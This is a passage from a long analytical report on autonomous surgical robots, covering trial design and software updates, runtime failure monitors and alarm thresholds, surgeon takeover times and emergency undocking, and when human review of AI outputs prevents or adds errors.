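Surgeons using an autonomous robot would no longer make the movements themselves, but they would still have to learn to choose suitable patients, position the instruments, recognise problems and take over. Researchers could train each team to a set standard before counting its patients towards the main result, but they should also report the training cases, because those patients bear the risk too.

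Software updates reduce the evidence for each version of the robot. If developers change the software halfway through a run of 1,000 operations without an injury, each version has a record of only 500, and the upper bound on its injury rate is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the robot did only 100 operations between updates, no version's bound would fall below about 3%. Combining the versions' records assumes that no update made the robot more likely to injure patients.

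The simplest way to handle software updates during a trial is to allow only urgent safety fixes, but the results may then describe an outdated product. The MASAI trial, for example, finished enrolling women in 2022 and published its main result in 2026. The alternative is to allow types of update specified in advance, test each new version on recorded and simulated cases before it operates on anyone, and report results by version. Trials should keep randomising patients throughout, so that the effects of an update aren't confused with those of a change in the hospital's patients or staff.

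### Harm from haste and harm from delay

Keyhole gallbladder surgery is the usual warning against adopting a procedure too quickly. Surgeons took it up rapidly from the late 1980s because patients had less pain and went home sooner. SAGES (2025), an American society of keyhole surgeons, says that media attention, patient demand, industry and competition between doctors also drove adoption, and that concern about bile duct injuries soon followed. De’Angelis and colleagues give injury rates of 0.4–1.5% for keyhole surgery and 0.2–0.3% for the open operation it replaced, although the keyhole rate has since fallen.

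The same history supports the case against delay. Keyhole surgery became the standard operation because it was better for most patients in most ways. If surgeons had waited for a trial large enough to settle the question of bile duct injury, many thousands of people would have had larger wounds and longer hospital stays in the meantime. Similarly, if a robot really does halve the injury rate, delaying its use leaves patients with injuries that it could have prevented.

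Suppose surgeons in a country remove 100,000 gallbladders a year and injure the bile duct in 0.3% of patients, or 300 people. If an autonomous robot would halve that rate, each year of delay results in 150 avoidable injuries. If the robot would instead triple the rate, as the Medicare comparison suggests can happen with a new tool, a year of general use causes 600 extra injuries. If these are the only two possibilities, immediate general use reduces the expected number of injuries only if the robot has more than an 80% chance of halving the rate. Eight successful operations on dead organs aren't enough evidence for that much confidence, and neither are results from the first few hundred patients.

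The balance changes where the alternative is worse. A robot that is slightly worse than an expert may still be the best option for a patient who would otherwise wait months, or who lives where no surgeon is available. The robot should then be compared with the care that patient would actually get. A hospital could abuse this argument to save money on surgeons, so the evidence should come from places where surgeons are in short supply.

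Randomisation also reduces the conflict between early access and good evidence. If there are too few robots for everyone at first, hospitals can allocate them by lottery. Patients who have to wait then form a fair comparison group for those who get the robot early, and the lottery doesn't delay anyone's treatment further.

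## Detecting failure during an operation and handing over control

Even a robot that had done well in a large trial would fail in some operations. To protect those patients, someone or something has to notice the failure in time to limit the harm. A runtime monitor is software that looks for signs of failure while the robot works. Several times a second, it scores how far the scene or the robot's movement departs from normal. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system warns the surgeon, pauses the robot or hands over control.

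### How a monitor scores a movement

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe FoMo-FD, a monitor for robots that learn from demonstrations, as SRT-H does. They used recordings of successful demonstrations to train a model of what the camera should show shortly after a given series of images and commands. During a task, the monitor takes a short series of images, the robot's next four commands and the resulting image. It then scores how unlikely that last image would be after a normal movement.

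When the robot closes its gripper on a needle and lifts, the needle should rise with the gripper. If the needle stays on the tissue, the score goes up, even though a still picture of a needle lying on tissue would look ordinary.

This method needs no examples of failure, which are scarce and risky to collect, but it can only detect unusual behavior. If a robot mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it with its usual smooth movement, it might get a normal score. FoMo-FD is designed to detect failures of execution, and Huang and colleagues leave checks on the procedure itself to future work.

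### Setting the threshold

A low threshold causes many false alarms, and a high one misses failures. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose a robot completes a task successfully 19 times, and the highest score in each run ranges from 12 to 40. The developers set the threshold at 40. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the first 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and setting off a false alarm.

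In general, developers with *N* successful runs who will tolerate a false-alarm rate of α sort the highest scores from low to high and use the one in position

(*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Huang and colleagues used 19 runs and a rate of 5%, which gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, or the 19th score. A rate of 1% would require at least 99 successful runs.

The calculation assumes that new runs are statistically interchangeable with the old ones, a property called exchangeability. A more inflamed gallbladder or a new camera can shift the data distribution and break this assumption, and the true false-alarm rate may then be much higher than 5%.

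Even when the assumption holds, 5% is the average false-alarm rate over all the sets of 19 runs the developers might have collected. The threshold from their particular set has a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a false-alarm rate above 10%.

The rate also applies to one task, not a whole operation. If SRT-H had a separate 5% threshold for each of its 17 tasks, and the false alarms were independent, 58% of flawless operations would have at least one. Reducing that share to 5% would take more than 300 successful runs of each task.

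Conformal calibration also puts no limit on missed failures. A monitor that never sounded an alarm would meet the 5% target, so developers have to measure separately how many failures the monitor detects.

### How well FoMo-FD detected failures

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks and 20 kinds of failure, including dropped needles, slipping grasps, a frozen camera and drops of blood drawn onto the images. Two tasks were simulated, and two were performed on synthetic tissue with a da Vinci research robot. They compared a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the instrument tip, with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace.

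| Task | Setting | Failures detected, wrist camera | Failures detected, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | Simulation | 118 of 120 | 52 of 120 |
| Placing a ring over a post | Simulation | 112 of 120 | 33 of 120 |
| Pulling back tissue | Real robot | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Inserting a shunt (a small tube) | Real robot | 37 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| All tasks | | 95.6% | 46.2% |

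False alarms occurred in two of the 80 successful runs with the wrist camera and in none with the fixed camera. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate for the wrist camera could plausibly be as high as 9%.

SRT-H's instrument cameras are too bulky for keyhole surgery, so a hospital might have only the endoscope, which the study did not test.

The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 99% of these but only 88% of the 90 failures the robot made by itself. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, although none of the tests involved real tissue.

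On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was only 0.07 seconds when blood covered the image, but 3.4 seconds when the needle started from an unusual position, long enough that a robot could have finished a cut.

### Warnings before a failure

A monitor that predicts failures could give people more time to respond. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to steer a wire and catheter through the veins of the brain to a site where doctors can implant electrodes. A separate program estimated the chance that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, and showed a warning when the estimate reached 50%. Unlike FoMo-FD, the program learned from both failed and successful attempts, all simulated.

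In simulation, the program warned before 205 of 206 failures. Across two routes and two sets of veins, it detected 99.3% to 100% of failures and gave false warnings in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. The median warning came 22 to 27 steps, or about three seconds, before the failure.

Some of this accuracy may come from elapsed time. Successful simulated runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and the limit was about 60 seconds, so a run still going near the limit was very likely to fail. One of the program's inputs was how far the attempt had progressed. If that input mostly reflected elapsed time, the program could have predicted many failures without detecting anything wrong with the wire.

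The results were worse on 3D-printed veins, where 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it was also high during many successful runs, so a surgeon using this system would have seen many false warnings. On the harder route, the average estimate stayed above the warning level for much of the second half of successful runs. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that movement, timing or tracking differed between the simulation and the physical model. Timing is a plausible cause, because the physical robot was much slower.

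### How many alarms are real

False alarms can outnumber real ones when failures are rare, which is also why most bowel-leak alarms were false at the hospital with few leaks. Suppose a monitor checks a robot at regular intervals, and 1% of those intervals come just before a failure. The monitor sounds an alarm in 95% of the intervals before a failure and in 5% of the others. In 10,000 intervals, it would give 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms would be real.

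If each interval lasted ten seconds, a surgeon would hear about 18 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot that asks for help too readily can overwhelm its human supervisors.

The table shows the share of alarms that would be real at other false-alarm rates and for a more reliable robot. The monitor catches 95% of failures in every case.

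| False-alarm rate per interval | 1% of intervals precede a failure | 0.1% of intervals precede a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 49% |

When a surgical robot fails less often, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false unless the monitor also improves, so surgeons have less reason to trust each alarm. If a superhuman robot failed a tenth as often, its monitor could raise only about a tenth as many false alarms and still keep the surgeon's trust.

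The 2.5% false-alarm rate for FoMo-FD can't be used in this table because it is the share of whole runs with an alarm, and each run contains many intervals. Developers should report false alarms per hour or per operation so that hospitals can estimate how many their staff would have to handle.

Sounding an alarm only when two monitors agree reduces false alarms but can leave many more failures undetected. When Huang and colleagues required both camera views to show a problem, they eliminated false alarms, but the detection rate fell to 45.6%.

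The system can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A slightly raised score might only slow the robot, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while a very high score might stop it. Robertshaw and colleagues used two thresholds. A 50% risk produced a visual warning, and the robot pulled back the wire only if the risk stayed above 80% for six steps in a row.

### When stopping is dangerous

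In the mouse experiment, the veterinarian could cut the power, which is a sensible safeguard for a needle that moves slowly towards a target. But a robot that stops during an operation on soft tissue can leave the patient in danger.

| What the robot is doing | If it freezes | If it lets go or withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping a bleeding vessel | The clamp keeps working as long as the grip holds | Bleeding starts again |
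| Passing a curved needle through tissue | Breathing can drag the tissue against the needle | A straight pull can tear the tissue |
| Trying to control a fresh bleed | Blood loss continues and hides the vessel | The same, but the surgeon has more room to work |
| Holding open scissors beside a duct | Tissue may move into the blades | Usually safe |

Teams that use surgeon-controlled robots already face this problem. In an emergency, they may have to undock the robot (detach it from the patient and move it away). Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries to agree on how to do this. All 40 people who answered the final round agreed that an arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way. Nearly all also wanted the camera to stay in if someone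 takes over with a hand-held keyhole instrument.

The panel agreed less about when the surgeon should stop operating. Thirty-four of 41 people agreed that the surgeon should stop as soon as the team decides to undock, even if the bleeding isn't under control. This was the lowest level of support for any statement that passed. The panel also agreed on a faster procedure for patients whose bleeding can't be controlled or whose heart or breathing is failing, in which the team removes the instruments immediately on the surgeon's instruction.

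An autonomous robot would need similar rules for every step, because stopping means something different for a clamp than for a pair of scissors. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide what should happen after each kind of alert before putting a system into use.

An automatic response also needs its own tests. Robertshaw and colleagues did not compare runs with and without automatic withdrawal of the wire. They point out that withdrawal could interrupt a run that would have recovered, or make the wire hit the vessel wall repeatedly.

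### How long a takeover lasts

A takeover involves more than grabbing the controls. Suppose an alarm sounds while a robot is clipping the cystic artery. The surgeon first has to notice the alarm, then understand what the robot was doing and what has gone wrong. Next comes a decision to let the robot correct itself, hold it still or take over. Only then can the surgeon move the instruments. The takeover prevents harm only if

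detection delay + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

If the monitor predicts the failure, the warning time takes the place of the detection delay and counts in the surgeon's favour.

A short literature search found no measured takeover times for autonomous surgical robots. The closest figures come from emergencies with surgeon-controlled robots. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, simulated a cardiac arrest 18 times with six experienced teams. On average, the teams began undocking after 12.8 seconds. Undocking then took 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with Medtronic's Hugo.

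These times are probably close to the best a hospital could expect. In an earlier study of real operations, where nobody was in a hurry, the same staff took 4 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock a Hugo.

A surgeon at a console also has to get to the patient if the team needs to open the abdomen or chest. In simulated chest surgery emergencies reported in *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, this took an average of 132 seconds from the decision to convert to open surgery. A patient bleeding at 200 mL a minute would lose about 440 mL in that time.

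Taking over at the console should be faster, since the robot can stay where it is. Driving may be the best comparison, although the evidence is not about surgery. University of Southampton researchers asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control of an automated car at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Space Daily's *Over to you automation* adds that drivers busy with another task took longer.

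| What researchers measured | Time | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD's average delay after a failure begins | 1 second | Simulated and bench-top surgical tasks |
| Warning before a failed wire movement | 3 seconds | Computer simulation |
| Drivers taking back control without an emergency | 2 to 26 seconds | Driving simulator |
| Team starting to undock the robot | 13 seconds | Simulated cardiac arrest |
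| Surgeon reaching the patient's side | 132 seconds | Simulated conversion to open surgery |

With three seconds' warning, only the fastest drivers would have taken over in time. The drivers had no reason to rush, so surgeons might respond faster in an emergency, but they also have to make sense of a more complicated scene than a motorway. The Southampton researchers advise designers to plan for the whole range of times, not just the average. The same advice applies to surgery, because if the average surgeon took over just in time, a large share would be too late.

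A surgeon can't be the main protection against failures that take only a second or two, so the robot has to respond to those by itself. The surgeon is more useful earlier, before an action that can't be undone. With SRT-H, a surgeon could approve each of the six clips and two cuts without slowing the operation much. The robot would wait for each approval, giving the surgeon time to examine the anatomy properly, though the surgeon might still approve a wrong cut.

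### Limits that don't depend on the AI

Some protection should work even if both the robot's AI and its monitor are wrong. A simple controller can limit how hard an instrument pushes, how fast it moves and where it may go. The robot in the rabbit experiment had such limits.

*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes virtual boundaries that keep a tool away from nerves, blood vessels and other dangerous areas. If the robot's map of the patient is misaligned by 3 mm, the boundaries will be too. The review cites an automatic check on this alignment that failed in more than 6% of cases. In the reviewers' own experiments, people who judged the alignment by eye did better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on.

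Boundaries suit bone better than soft tissue, because bone keeps its shape and a bile duct moves whenever the robot pulls on the gallbladder. If software redraws the boundary from the same camera images the robot uses, one mistake about the anatomy can put both the scissors and the boundary in the wrong place. A force limit avoids this problem, but it needs a force sensor, and SRT-H's training data contained no force measurements. A force limit also can't prevent a gentle cut in the wrong place. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can't avoid a hazard its sensors can't detect.

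### What the surgeon needs to see and do

The stop control should be within reach of both the surgeon and the bedside assistant, and should work even if the main software crashes. By default, it should probably make the instruments hold still and keep their grip on any vessel, with a separate control to release it, because letting go can be as dangerous as carrying on. Staff need to know in advance what each control does.

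The surgeon also needs to see what the robot is about to do. Cho and colleagues suggest showing the planned path over the image of the patient, or first running the movement on a digital copy of the anatomy. This works well for drilling bone along a fixed line, but it is harder with a robot like SRT-H, which generates only about two seconds of movement at a time. The display could name the next task and outline the tube the robot is about to cut, which would let a surgeon catch a mistake about anatomy that FoMo-FD might miss.

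A display can also show how confident the robot is. Cho and colleagues cite work on STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, in which control moved between the robot and the operator according to the robot's confidence. The operator spent less time working than with manual control. This approach depends on accurate confidence estimates, and the wire-steering study shows how easily these can be wrong outside a simulator.

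Someone who can finish the operation by hand also has to be ready. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected their surgeon to be physically present even when the robot did the work. The times above support that expectation. A surgeon who supervises from another building can take over the instruments if the connection holds, but can't open an abdomen. Ryan and colleagues' panel wanted gown and gloves ready from the moment the team first tries to control a bleed, and agreed that a properly trained bedside assistant could begin opening the abdomen before the surgeon arrives. A hospital where one surgeon supervises several robots needs a plan for two robots failing at once.

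### Rehearsing failure

Practice helps teams respond much faster. In Hübler and colleagues' simulations, the average time from the cardiac arrest to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 seconds in the third, which was held unannounced three to five months later. The teams saved time by starting sooner and communicating better, while undocking itself got no faster. The share of teams that announced the emergency properly rose from 33% in the first round to 83% in the third.

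Other studies also suggest that rehearsal helps. In *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery*, teams practised responding to a major bleed and a robot fault at the same time. Errors on a weighted checklist fell from 38 to 17, and undocking took 40 seconds less. A review, *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, cites a series of 20 simulations in which the time to convert to open surgery fell by 55%. All of these studies are small, and none shows that rehearsal saves lives, which would be hard to test because such emergencies are so rare.

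Many teams will need practice at emergency undocking. Only 28 of the 52 people on Ryan and colleagues' panel worked in a unit with a formal undocking procedure, although 35 had been through at least one emergency undocking.

Existing drills begin with an obvious emergency, such as a stopped heart or a robot that won't respond. Teams working with an autonomous robot would also need to rehearse less obvious failures, such as the robot moving smoothly towards the wrong duct with no alarm, or the monitor sounding an alarm when nothing looks wrong. Trainers could replay recordings of real robot failures in a simulator, stop the replay at an unexpected moment and measure how long each surgeon takes to regain safe control. Designers could use these times in place of the takeover times they currently have to borrow from studies of driving.

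## When human review prevents errors and when it adds them

A surgeon who can overrule an AI system will correct some of its errors but will sometimes overrule it when it was right. As the system improves, there are fewer errors for the surgeon to correct and more correct outputs that the surgeon could wrongly overrule.

### When review helps

Suppose an AI system gets a share *a* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also replaces a share *f* of the correct outputs with wrong ones. The final error rate is

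*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Without review the error rate would be *a*, so review helps only if

*ad* > (1 − *a*)*f*

In the table, the same reviewer checks 10,000 outputs from three different systems, correcting half of all errors and introducing errors into 1% of correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review | Review helps if *f* is below |
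|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 | 12.5% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 0.1% |

The reviewer nearly halves the worst system's errors, barely changes the second system's and multiplies the best system's by more than five.

As with the bowel-leak alarms, most overrides are mistakes when errors are rare, even if the reviewer is careful.

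Reviewers who ignored the system and always used their own judgement would have their own error rate. If they are worse than the system at the task, they can help only by overriding it selectively. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to prevent more errors than they add. If it is wrong 0.2% of the time, they must be more than 499 times as likely. This is possible for some mistakes. For example, a nurse who cannot remove a kidney can still see that a robot is about to operate on the wrong one.

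### When some errors do more harm than others

The condition so far counts every error equally. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done harm *H*, and each one the reviewer adds does harm *K*, review helps if

*adH* > (1 − *a*)*fK*

Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 100,000 decisions, and 20 of them would be catastrophic. A reviewer catches 16 of the catastrophic errors and none of the others, and wrongly overrides 0.5% of the correct decisions, or 499. Review therefore raises the total number of errors from 200 to 683. If a wrong override only leads to an extra scan, the reviewer is still worth having as long as a catastrophic error is more than about 31 times as bad as an extra scan.

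Hospitals can reduce *K* by having reviewers ask for another test instead of substituting their own answer. This is less reliable during an operation, because pausing can injure the patient.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers *d*. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

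The results give rough values for *d* and *f*. The last column shows the formula's result for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was wrong (*d*) | Wrong when the suggestion was right (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
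| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Only the most experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, and only by about one percentage point. Some of the errors radiologists added were probably small, since two careful readers can easily put the same mammogram in neighbouring categories. It is also hard to know how far the figures apply to a better system. Radiologists who rarely saw a wrong suggestion might override fewer correct ones, but they might also stop looking for mistakes.

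Doctors can also trust a system too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. The published percentages imply that the AI was right about 82–85% of the time, while examiners using it were right about 74% of the time. The examiners added roughly two and a half to three errors for each one they corrected. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it.

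Whether people trust AI too much or too little varies with the person and the task. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those less. By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in an experiment cited in the paper relied little on AI advice of any kind.

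Automation bias also gets worse as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This matters a great deal for superhuman systems, because outputs that exceed human ability are the hardest for people to verify.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which nobody's health was at stake. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had mostly ignored the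 chatbot.

### Doctors with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which some doctors could use a language model as well as their usual resources and the rest had only the usual resources. The 50 doctors, about half of them still in training, each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

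The doctors had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. The marking may explain part of the gap between the model's scores and the doctors'. Points were given for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis and the next steps, and a model can write such lists more thoroughly than a doctor in a hurry. But that would not explain why doctors who could use the model barely outscored those who couldn't.

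Later trials are somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when doctors are trained to use AI.

The copilot study tested an AI system that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. The 40% is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because those doctors made the same error without seeing the AI's suggestion, so eliminating automation bias would not have prevented it.

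### Teams compared with the better member

A team of a person and an AI system can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Teams improved on the person's performance when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI's performance when the AI was better.

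Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. The new analysis covers 420 papers, with almost no overlap between the two sets of studies.

| Teams compared with | Results pooled | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the person and the AI | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

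If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better member's results. The condition predicts this pattern for a capable system and a reviewer who can't tell its errors from its correct outputs.

Results varied widely across the experiments behind these averages, few of the experiments measured the AI alone, and medicine was only one of the fields covered. A hospital therefore can't use −0.35 as a forecast for its own staff, but the studies do show that the right comparison is with the AI alone. Even when a product improves surgeons' performance, their patients may do better or worse than they would with the AI alone. A trial that only compares surgeons with and without AI can't show which.

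### Loss of skill

If people practise a task less because a machine does it, they may get worse at spotting the machine's mistakes. If the machine's error rate is 2% and the share of errors that reviewers catch (*d*) falls from 50% to 30%, review would add more errors than it prevents once the rate of wrong overrides passed 0.6%, down from 1.0%.

The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence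 interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

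The later group had fewer women (55% compared with 62%), which should have raised rather than lowered its detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues say in The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, so one tired team is unlikely to explain it. They also report a larger fall in centres that started with higher rates. A centre whose rate was high partly by luck would tend to fall back anyway, so this finding is weaker support than it seems. In their reply to critics, they describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials.

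A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
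|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient mix, neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the raw counts are compatible with changes from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. That is reassuring for a doctor who gives up AI permanently, but much less so for a hospital whose software suddenly fails, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. The studies also measured different outcomes, and several of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did few colonoscopies in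 the last period.

Training with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better, but the study covered only six doctors.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Surgery would need more of both than colonoscopy does, because a doctor whose polyp software fails can carry on more or less as before, while a surgeon who takes over from a robot may have to do the hardest part of an operation they no longer perform themselves.

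### Who should have the final say

Many surgeons think the surgeon should make the final decision when AI is used in an operation. "Human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers", Prokar Dasgupta says in King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026). *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, which Dasgupta co-wrote, gives three reasons. Liability would otherwise be unclear, AI will struggle with emergencies and unusual cases, and surgeons understand the situation in the operating theatre best. The paper proposes that the AI should offer several options for the next step, each with its chance of success, and the surgeon should select one, change it if necessary and carry it out.

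The second and third reasons are claims about *a* and *d*. They are convincing for an emergency, where the system is more likely to be wrong and the surgeon may know something it doesn't. They are much weaker for a routine task at which the system has outperformed surgeons, and the paper itself forecasts that AI will predict the outcomes of surgical decisions better than surgeons can. Choosing at every step also gives the surgeon many chances to spoil a correct plan. If a surgeon did so 1% of the time at each of 17 steps, 16% of otherwise flawless operations would include at least one change for the worse.

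The liability argument for human review doesn't depend on error rates. A society might reasonably accept some extra errors so that a person is always accountable for the result, but patients should know that this is the reason for the review.

In *The Bot is Up! The Precautionary Principle and the HOT-Bot Framework*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) also argue that a surgeon should always be able to override the robot, but only "for now". In one of their invented cases, a robot operating without a surgeon's attention misses a treatable cancer beside its target, and the patient learns of it six months later. This is an argument about catastrophes. When errors are weighed by the harm they cause, it supports keeping the override if the surgeon is reasonably likely to see what the robot missed and wrong overrides are fairly harmless.

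Medical AI researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that people and AI should have separate roles instead of checking each other's work on the same case. AutoAnalysis offers some support for this. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

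When the AI and doctors handle separate cases, doctors can't wrongly override the AI, but they also can't correct its errors. The number of errors therefore depends on how cases are assigned. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are routine and 100 are unusual, and that the AI misjudges 0.5% of the routine patients and 10% of the unusual ones, while doctors misjudge 1.5% of the routine patients and 6% of the unusual ones.

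| Who decides | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | 19.5 |
| AI decides every case | 14.5 |
| AI decides the routine cases, doctors the unusual ones | 10.5 |
| The same, but AI keeps half of the unusual cases by mistake, chosen at random | 12.5 |
| The same, but that half includes all the unusual cases it gets wrong | 17.5 |

The last row shows the dangerous case, because a system that doesn't recognise an unusual patient may well misdiagnose that patient too. If so, dividing the work is worse than letting the AI decide everything, because the cases sent to doctors are all unusual ones that the AI would have got right.

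A third position is that autonomy should widen task by task as evidence accumulates. Dasgupta and his co-authors partly agree. They expect surgeons to delegate specific tasks, but want them to stay in charge and rely on each system as much as its demonstrated reliability warrants. This position fits the condition best because it lets the answer vary with *a*, *d* and *f*, and between tasks such as stitching a wound and deciding whether to cut a duct.

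A hospital needs about 1,500 consecutive outputs without an error to show that a system's error rate is below 0.2%. It needs about 3,000 correct outputs without a wrong override to show that its reviewers wrongly override less than 0.1% of correct outputs. A system with a 0.2% error rate makes only about three errors in 1,500 outputs, far too few to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch. Until a hospital has this evidence for a task, a surgeon's approval before each irreversible step is a sensible default, provided someone records what the approvals achieve.

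*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes a record that could show whether human review prevents errors or adds them. It includes the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, and counts changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Few researchers collect this data. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* found no study in its field designed to test whether wrong AI advice could lead clinicians to change a correct reading.

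### Checking a system that knows more than its reviewer

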